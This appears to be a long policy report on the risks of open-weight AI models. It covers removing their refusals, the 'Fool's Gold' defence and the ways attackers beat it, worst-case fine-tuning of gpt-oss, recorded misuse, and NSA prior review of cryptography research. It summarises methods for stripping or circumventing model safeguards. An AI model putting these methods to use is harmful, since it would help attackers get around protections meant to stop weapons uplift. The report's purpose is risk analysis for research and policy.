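A 90% failure rate is not much of a barrier by itself. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of a fatal flaw, about six in 64 would have none, so the defence depends on the attacker being unable to identify those six. Russinovich found that comparing 64 answers to the same question was enough to reconstruct a fully correct procedure for 2 of 24 questions on one model and 15 of 24 on another. Outside information helped the attacker more. When the attacker could draw on unchecked answers from a different model that had lost its safeguards, the share of flawed answers from the best-defended model fell from 83% to 30%.

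The method also does nothing when someone gets a harmful answer by wording a request cleverly, because the refusals are still in place. It is useless if a copy of the model from before the defence is public, so it can protect only new models. It could also harm people who download an altered model for innocent reasons and believe its answers. In Russinovich's tests, 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have made a procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

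Unlike refusal training, *Fool's Gold* has something like a key, because the developer must keep the undefended version of the model secret. That version is a bad key for the same reasons any other set of weights would be, and an attacker can partly replace it with another capable model or a good textbook.

### Whether a secret recipe would help

As the Llama case showed, keeping the recipe secret does not stop people from removing refusals. Keeping particular parts of it secret might do more. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents their filter removed. This was sensible, because an attacker could use that ready-made collection of dangerous text to teach a filtered model the missing subject. The protection is modest, since the documents came from public sources. A developer could likewise describe its filter without publishing everything the filter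 caught.

Publishing training checkpoints is a harder case. Goodfire needed Ai2's checkpoints to trace the lost refusals, but an attacker could use an early checkpoint to avoid any defence the developer added later. The defence in *Fool's Gold* requires the developer to hide the undefended copy of the model, and an early checkpoint would be such a copy. Filtering the pretraining data avoids this conflict because every later checkpoint lacks the knowledge that was filtered out. Developers that want to publish checkpoints for research therefore have a reason to prefer filtering.

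A detailed account of a defence may also help attackers adapt to it. Russinovich tested *Fool's Gold* on the assumption that attackers would know how it worked, as Kerckhoffs would have advised. Neither Russinovich nor O'Brien and colleagues compared attackers who knew the recipe with attackers who did not, so the advantage of knowing it remains unmeasured. That advantage is probably small for ordinary refusals, which attackers already remove easily without the recipe. It could be larger for a future defence that is hard to break.

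### Separating the two risks

If the weights are already public, the harm that a recipe adds is

$$H(\text{weights and recipe}) - H(\text{weights})$$

where $H$ is the expected harm from each release. For the removal of refusals, this difference is probably close to zero. If the weights are secret, the comparison is between publishing the recipe and publishing nothing, and the harm comes from different people:

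| What the developer publishes | What it gives an attacker | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | A capable model whose refusals are cheap to remove | Hardware to run it, and some skill or someone else's altered copy |
| A recipe without weights | A way to make another model more useful, and clues to gaps in the original's training | A capable model and enough computing power to train it |
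| Finished weights and a recipe | The same cheap removal, with more detail about any special defences | Hardware and some skill |
| Weights from before safety training | A model that never had the later safeguards | Hardware, and possibly further training to make it useful |

People who argue about openness often treat these risks as one. Toh and Jain, for example, would let anyone download small models for education, with open recipes where feasible, but would keep the weights of frontier models private. They reason that a developer loses control of released weights and that its safety tests do not cover altered copies. These reasons barely apply to a company that publishes its recipe but keeps its model on its own servers.

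Publishing a recipe can also reduce the harm from weights that are already public. A company whose fine-tuning has accidentally weakened a model's refusals could use the developer's original training examples to test for the damage and train the refusals back in. If the developer has kept those examples secret, the company has to make its own or accept a less safe model. Publishing the examples would not stop anyone who wants to remove the refusals.

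The order of publication matters too. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. The company first gave the model to vetted security partners for testing in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer could publish the details of its defences during the early stages, while it can still change the model, much as NIST invited attacks on HAWK before any product used it.

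## Added danger and observed misuse after safeguards are removed

Removing a model's refusals takes few resources, but the danger depends on how much the altered model can help. A model with little knowledge of chemistry may answer a question about nerve agents incorrectly. People arguing about open weights often merge three questions: whether a safeguard can be removed, whether the altered model lets anyone do more harm than before, and whether anyone has observed such harm. Research on tamper resistance shows that attackers can remove the refusals of open-weight models. Added harm is harder to establish because it depends on what else an attacker could have used. Misuse is also hard to observe because someone who runs a model on their own computer may leave no record that anyone else can read.

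### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what people could already do without it. Sceptics usually compare a model with a search engine and argue that it only repeats what is already online. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested this argument. Software ran the web searches a competent person might have tried, and graders judged how much further each model's answer went. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate content detailed enough to act on. Only two of the 27 had had their refusals removed, so most of the models that went beyond public information were unaltered.

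Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they are better evidence of danger than grades for a model's answers, which don't show whether a person could use them. *AI and Biological Risk* describes one trial in which Meta's Llama 3 gave no significant help to people with low or moderate skill who were planning a chemical or biological attack. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, a closed model from 2025, the uplift was 2.53 times. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable but could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards. The trials are not directly comparable, but they suggest that newer models beat the search-engine baseline more easily. Even with a good plan, though, a person would still have much to do to produce a working weapon.

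Other open models are usually a more demanding baseline. A new model that is no better than one people can already download adds little danger, even if it is dangerous in itself. Closed models are the most capable baseline, but their developers can watch for misuse and close accounts. It is therefore fair to compare a new model with what an attacker can get from closed models despite their safeguards, which can be a lot. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The office's investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

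### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train such a model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused requests, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the other danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a worrying level.

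OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model below that level, and with three open-weight models from China:

| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point ahead on one in-house test and behind on the rest; about level on outside tests | Behind or level on every test |
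| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 | Ahead overall, mostly by small margins | No comparison |
| Human experts | Ahead on long written answers, behind at finding faults in laboratory procedures | No comparison |

Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attacks in the simulated computer networks without hints. On the professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but making that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

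These results helped OpenAI decide to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group concluded that even the altered version did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which they used as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the public o3. The altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than that version, but it could still have added to what people could get from the public one. If o3's safeguards worked even partly, the scores understate the marginal risk.

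The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues gave extra training only to their own model, gpt-oss, so they probably overstated its lead and therefore the risk it added. It would have been most useful to compare gpt-oss with rivals that had received the same training, but they lacked the capacity to do this. They also relied mostly on harmless tests of relevant skills, and some of the differences between models were within the margin of error.

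The study is also some of the best evidence on how much a strong training recipe would help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective in-house methods, which no outsider had. The biology scores improved mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. The extra cybersecurity training made hardly any difference, which they attribute to the extensive training gpt-oss had already had in carrying out tasks. Even a leading company's secret recipe may therefore add rather little for someone who has a finished open-weight model. The study did not test whether such a recipe would help a group with a capable model that had no post-training, which is where publication seems most likely to matter.

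### How small steps add up

A baseline made of earlier open models rises with each release. Let $h_i$ be the harm people could do with the best open model after release $i$, and suppose that developers accept any release that adds less than some limit $\tau$. After $n$ releases, the total increase is

$$h_n - h_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - h_{i-1})$$

This can be almost $n\tau$. If the limit is 5 points and each release adds 4, then 12 releases add 48 points, even though each developer can truthfully say its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

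The open models of the following year show how quickly the baseline can move. In November 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Eight months later, government testers had two newer open models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. OpenAI had tested gpt-oss on different networks, so the comparison is rough, but open models had clearly become much better at this kind of work.

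A developer could avoid the problem by comparing every release with what was public on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit on risk. But it might then withhold a model when an equally dangerous one is already public, which protects nobody. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single developer whose rivals will publish regardless. An absolute limit makes more sense as a rule for the whole field because, as Shevlane and Dafoe argued, researchers should not assume that somebody else would publish anyway.

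### Open models in late 2026

By late 2026, the gpt-oss study was a poor guide to the risk from new releases. Its main closed comparison, o3, dated from the spring of 2025, and the best open models had long since passed it. One measure of their progress is how long ago closed models had the same ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several estimates of this lag in *Open-weight models*, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its own estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best models available that December.

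| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The public figures may therefore understate the lag. But even a lag of ten months would put the best open models of December 2026 level with the closed models of February 2026.

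The lag gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. It also limits how much harm one developer can prevent by withholding a model. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months, releasing one today adds roughly four months of exposure.

Governments have tested open models most thoroughly in cybersecurity. UK AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and models from up to seven months earlier on simulated networks. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Low cost adds to the danger, and test scores don't capture it. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

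The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was well behind the best American models. Kimi K3 averaged step 17 on the simulated network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It was also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, but it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a route through it, so success there does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

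The testers did not have to remove Kimi K3's safeguards, because the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting the attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but this hardly slowed UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. An attacker would gain little from removing these models' safeguards for these tasks. The danger comes from the models' abilities, and from the fact that nobody can monitor or withdraw the models.

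Those abilities extend to real software. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. This confirms the concern about the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, though the evidence comes from a test, not a criminal attack.

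The public evidence on biology is thinner. UK AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking. If that is right, open models have probably reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards. Wallace and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. An uplift trial of a current open model without refusals would test this much better than inferring it from general scores.

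### What people have done with AI models

The strongest evidence of misuse is a confirmed incident in which the model is known. Breaking Defense (2026) cites a 2025 attack in Las Vegas and an alleged 2026 case in Canada, both involving ordinary ChatGPT. The Las Vegas attacker, a soldier who blew up a truck outside a hotel, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Removing safeguards played no part in either case, because the model was closed and unaltered.

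Members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram began using AI years ago, according to former members whom Juelich interviewed. dexteringram reports in *The Handler Was the App* that Juelich's research drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. In one account, fighters on motorcycles kept dying in the trenches around army bases. Their commander asked a chatbot how to jump a gap that wide, and the riders practised until they could do it, then took a base. This account rests on testimony rather than a chat log. Refusals are unlikely to prevent this kind of use, because a question about jumping a motorcycle over a ditch looks harmless and an unaltered model would probably have answered it.

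Tech Against Terrorism's tracker has a larger but less informative collection. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the tracker contains more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The article does not name the tools, so readers can't tell whether anyone used a model without refusals. A link between a chatbot and a death also doesn't show that the attack would have failed without the chatbot.

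Open weights have probably made the most difference to the production of child sexual abuse images. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) called open models the perpetrators' tool of choice because they run on a person's own device with few opportunities for moderation. A closed service can block such requests and report the person who makes them. Alignment recipes mostly concern language models rather than these image generators, but the case shows that criminals will choose open models when privacy matters enough. They benefit from running the model privately as well as from any removal of safeguards.

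Companies' reports about misuse of their own models are weaker evidence, since outsiders usually can't check them. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in the first large espionage campaign in which AI carried out almost all of the hacking, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). A year later, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* referred to a new revelation that people had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Claude is a closed model, so neither case involved removing safeguards from downloaded weights. Someone with a sufficiently capable open model might have preferred it, but these cases don't show that anyone needed one.

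Company reports of misuse mostly concern closed models, because Anthropic can see what its customers ask Claude, but Moonshot cannot see what people do with copies of Kimi K3 on their own computers. A count of these reports would therefore make closed models look like the bigger problem even if criminals used open and closed models equally. Police reports are less biased because investigators can search a suspect's computer, but they come late, and only after somebody has attracted suspicion.

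The weakest evidence is that altered models are easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism's two models without refusals complied with 89% and 100% of its harmful requests, so the alteration works. But a model that complies doesn't necessarily give competent help, and *Guardrails Under Test* acknowledges that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. Many people also download them to write fiction, do research, or avoid needless refusals. In the same pilot, compliance across the models rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request was research instead of harm, so an unaltered model would have been enough for many requests.

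The recorded cases are better evidence that people misuse AI than that removing safeguards has made the misuse worse. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Guardrails Under Test* agrees with most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion about open models, arguing that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is itself cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. This argument depends on the model being easy to run, which is true of small models, but the largest still need expensive hardware or a willing host.

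Opinion may be changing fastest on cybersecurity. In October 2026, after a wave of serious software flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the risks had started to materialise. This reconsideration is notable because Lambert has long worked on open models. But a surge in reported flaws doesn't show how many attacks occurred, or whether the people who found the flaws used open or closed models.

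### Why the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence

None of these cases clearly turned on a language model whose refusals someone had removed. How reassuring that is depends on the chance that such a case would come to light. Suppose there have been $n$ cases of misuse, and each has an independent chance $q$ that investigators discover it and identify the model. The probability of recording none is

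$$(1-q)^n$$

To illustrate, $q$ might be 30% for a closed service that monitors its users and 2% for a model on a private computer. With the closed service, fifty cases would leave no record less than once in 50 million times, so an empty record would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than 50. With the model on a private computer, fifty cases would leave no record 36% of the time, so we would learn very little from an empty record.

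There are good reasons to think $q$ is low. Someone running a model on a private computer needs no account, and no company logs or checks the requests. Even legitimate use is difficult to follow. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. Prosecutions also come months or years after the conduct. Open models that can complete a simulated attack on a company network have existed only since July 2026, so court records could hardly contain many cases involving them.

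An attack that killed hundreds of people would be noticed even if investigators never identified the model used. The absence of such attacks is therefore evidence that open models have not yet made them easy, although it is weak evidence about fraud, harassment or small intrusions. The lack of recorded misuse also does not support the claim that models without safeguards are already causing great harm, since records would be missing if there were no harm too.

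*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that there would be a warning before a catastrophe, because AI would make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and a government would react strongly to the first few deaths. The best objection, which the essay also gives, is that biological terrorism is so rare and AI is improving so quickly that there may be no attempted attacks between those two points. The government's reaction could also come too late for models people have already downloaded.

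### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that something has already gone wrong and try to explain why. In October 2026 the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper examines mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

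Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, explained in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a major event means a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds. The cases in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker average roughly two deaths each. That comparison leaves out injuries and damage, but it suggests that most recorded incidents are far smaller than the major events described in the pre-mortem.

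Casper expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction is plausible but not very bold, since it excludes only closed models with good safeguards, and it does little to show how much of the danger comes from openness. If the Government Accountability Office could get attack plans from four leading chatbots, many closed models may be poorly protected. The prediction would be more useful with a probability for each kind of model.

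The definition sets the size of the attack precisely, but investigators would still have to decide whether AI had enabled it. Asking a chatbot for directions, for example, is very different from relying on it to design a weapon. The pre-mortem is best read as a list of failures to prevent, not as further evidence that they have occurred. It is also not fully independent of the other research, because Juelich is also one of its authors and Casper's earlier papers supply much of the evidence on safeguard removal.

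### Defensive uses of models without refusals

Defenders sometimes need the same kind of help as attackers. A security team may have to analyse malicious code or work out how an intruder got in, and a refusal delays it during an attack. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate its break-in without having to remove the model's safeguards, so that case supports using models that rarely refuse such work more than it supports removing safeguards.

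Safety testers also need models without refusals. A refusal can hide an ability, so a tester who counts only the answers may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Wallace and colleagues report that the released gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, but scored above the human experts once its refusals were removed. UK AISI and CAISI likewise tested the leading American models with their external safeguards turned off.

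*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* counts this kind of research as a benefit of open models, because outside researchers can study them without refusals, retrain them as they like and examine their internal activity. This work may help prevent AI systems from escaping human control. But according to the essay, the economic benefits of releasing models capable enough to help with biological weapons probably would not outweigh the expected deaths. It estimates that to outweigh those deaths, open weights would have to add 0.1% to 1% more to GDP than offering the same model only as a service.

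A commenter replying to the essay questioned how much of the research benefit depends on the most capable models. The commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and thought they mostly used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the Ai2 research also used models in or below that range. If small models are enough, a developer could publish those and keep its most dangerous model closed without losing much of the research benefit. This argument would be weaker if small models acquired the same dangerous abilities, or if the behaviour researchers wanted to study appeared only in large models.

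Companies can also give vetted users access to a version without refusals. This works well for planned tests but less well in emergencies. A small firm that discovers an intruder may have no agreement with any AI company, and its logs may contain passwords or customer records that it can't send to one. With an open model on its own servers, it can start work at once.

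## Government and voluntary review before research is published

Nobody can recall a paper or a set of weights after release, so any inspection has to happen beforehand. In prior review, a government or another body inspects research before publication. Review can be compulsory, with penalties for publishing without permission, or voluntary, with the reviewer giving only advice. American cryptographers have faced both kinds, and in December 2026 the NSA was reportedly considering a new version for AI companies.

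### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new academic work on cryptography. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports by circulating papers about encryption. Meyer gave only his home address, but two reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied any part in the letter. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the NSA's director later cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

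Martin Hellman of Stanford and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present work at an IEEE symposium that October. In Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) account, Hellman asked the university's lawyer for advice, explaining that he had tried to avoid trouble by asking the NSA which subjects to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. The lawyer thought that publishing was legal, but Hellman remembers him adding that if a court found Hellman guilty, Stanford could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting the students speak, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Merkle and Pohlig stood on the stage while Hellman gave the talks.

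At MIT, Ronald Rivest and two colleagues had just invented RSA, a workable public-key cipher, and 7,000 people had requested the report. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Rivest stopped sending copies on the advice of MIT's lawyers and later resumed. The government prosecuted nobody. One unofficial letter about an unclear law interrupted the mailing and kept two students silent, but the results still came out.

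### Secrecy orders and research grants

The government had a firmer legal basis for controlling patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October. The power applied only to people who wanted a patent, and Landau points out that it did not cover scientific papers.

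The NSA also reviewed some of the grant applications that cryptographers sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of basic research. It had approved the application from Rivest that funded work on RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". When Leonard Adleman, another inventor of RSA, applied for a grant, the NSA offered to fund the work itself. Adleman protested, fearing that the agency would classify his results, and the NSF gave him the grant in December 1980. The NSF required him to show it any results that might need classifying and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided.

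Rivest's grant shows a difficulty with any prior review. The reviewers had full legal access to the proposal and all the expertise they needed, but they still missed one of the most important results in cryptography.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Admiral Bobby Inman, who took over the NSA in the summer of 1977, first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act. Under that act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen thought of it, and lawyers call such information "born classified". The Carter administration and Congress were both trying to loosen the Pentagon's controls, so the bill made no progress and Inman turned to persuasion.

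In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members were mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they had not been able to judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. (None of them had sought a security clearance.) Early in 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial instead:

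1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see papers on.
2. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
3. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.

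No author or journal had to take part, or to follow the advice.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. He thought the agency should protect its codebreaking by being better at it than everyone else, as it always had. An NSF advisory panel also criticized the scheme, which it thought was likely to damage American research.

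### How many papers the NSA saw

By Wallerstein's count, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982. It thought two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau counts 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. On either count, about 95% of the papers passed without changes.

These numbers show that the scheme was painless, but not that it worked, because an author with a result the NSA would object to could choose not to submit it. The agency worried about this and told Wallerstein's panel that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, presumably because a journal's referees would already have read anything dangerous.

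Suppose that an author submits a dangerous paper with probability $c$, the reviewer recognises the danger with probability $r$, and the author then agrees to hold the paper back with probability $k$. Review stops the paper with probability

$$c \times r \times k$$

With invented but fairly generous values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, this is about 0.32, so about two out of three dangerous papers are still published. A compulsory scheme can push $c$ and $k$ towards 1, but it does not raise $r$, which is where the NSA failed with Rivest's grant.

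Accounts differ on whether the scheme ended. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Both could be true if the NSA never withdrew the invitation but authors stopped accepting it. In 1982 a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year. An informal arrangement can work in a field that small, but it is much harder to maintain once companies around the world employ cryptographers.

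Diffie and Landau describe how the government had meanwhile shifted its attention from research to export controls on products. Inman later concluded that his fears had been exaggerated, because foreign governments and companies adopted encryption much more slowly than he expected. When asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly the academics could produce systems to protect American companies.

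### The disclosures of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not think there was an immediate and widespread threat.

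The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the call. A mathematician who studies cryptography told Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

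Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. The companies had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening their models' safeguards against helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

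Anthropic chose not to publish in full in this case because the affected systems were already in use. A few months earlier, it had published its attack on HAWK in full, when no product depended on that scheme.

No official has named the weakened algorithms. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that someone had broken P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular encryption library, inferred something similar from the list of methods in the NSA's guidance. Soghoian (2026) collects these clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and explains that, with nothing better to go on, the owners of millions of systems now have to hurry without knowing what to replace first. A rushed upgrade can itself knock out important services.

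### The reported NSA rules

The public statements do not mention new rules. The evidence for those is the Reuters story mentioned earlier, which relies on two anonymous sources and also ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said the NSA might require clearances and a first look at findings, and might also limit how far commercial users can probe ciphers with AI. Three companies had reportedly paused their research at the agency's request, including Google, which had effectively stopped in November, and Anthropic, which one source said had been on hold since October.

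*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that The New York Times had already reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody had reported the pause at Google. Reuters could not find out whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters's questions.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention a pause in their joint statement, but they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company that had reluctantly accepted a pause might well cite that view, but this doesn't confirm that either company did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming a pause in a podcast, where he said the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle how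 this work happens and "who sees what when".

### Whether a few laboratories are easier to control

If the reports are accurate, the NSA is asking for much more than it got in 1981:

| | Voluntary scheme of 1981 | Rules reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | A few dozen people, mostly academics | A few companies with very capable models |
| When the NSA sees a result | At the same time as the journal | Before publication, with a first look |
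| What it can influence | The text of a paper | Also who may do the work, and what customers can do with a model |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | Unknown |
| Appeal | A committee of five | None reported |

Seeing research before others do would close the gap the NSA complained about in 1982. Limits on what a model will do are a new kind of control, because a company can make its model refuse to work on ciphers, while the NSA could not have stopped Hellman from thinking about them.

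Such rules should be easier to enforce than anything Inman could have tried. If the reports are right, requests to three companies halted some of the world's most advanced work, apparently without a new law. Enforcement is also easier because the obstacle for everyone else is access to a model. The computing for the attack on HAWK cost only about $100,000, which a university or a foreign intelligence agency could easily afford.

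The arrangement lasts only until somebody outside it has a good enough model. If $N$ outside groups are searching independently, each with the same constant chance of success per month, and one group alone would take $m$ months on average, then the first discovery comes after an average of

$$\frac{m}{N}$$

months. Take $m$ to be 24. With three groups, the secret lasts eight months, and with 24 groups it lasts one. While only a handful of laboratories can do the work, $N$ is tiny. It jumps when a company releases an open-weight model with the same ability, because then anyone can join in.

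One of the Reuters sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, which is close to Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model. The real delay may be longer, because these estimates measure general ability and start from models already on sale, whereas unreleased models found the weaknesses. But Anthropic's pause had already used up nearly two months of that time. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, expect to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, and plenty of organisations will be slower. Secrecy probably gives defenders some extra months, but these help only if people use them to replace the weak cryptography, so the public warning of December 2 was as important as keeping the methods secret.

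The case for pausing the research is weaker than the case for delaying publication. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that restricting the search for flaws could leave Americans more exposed, and a laboratory that has paused its research can't warn anyone about the next weakness. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". That seems right over years, but a partial monopoly on the models may be enough over six months.

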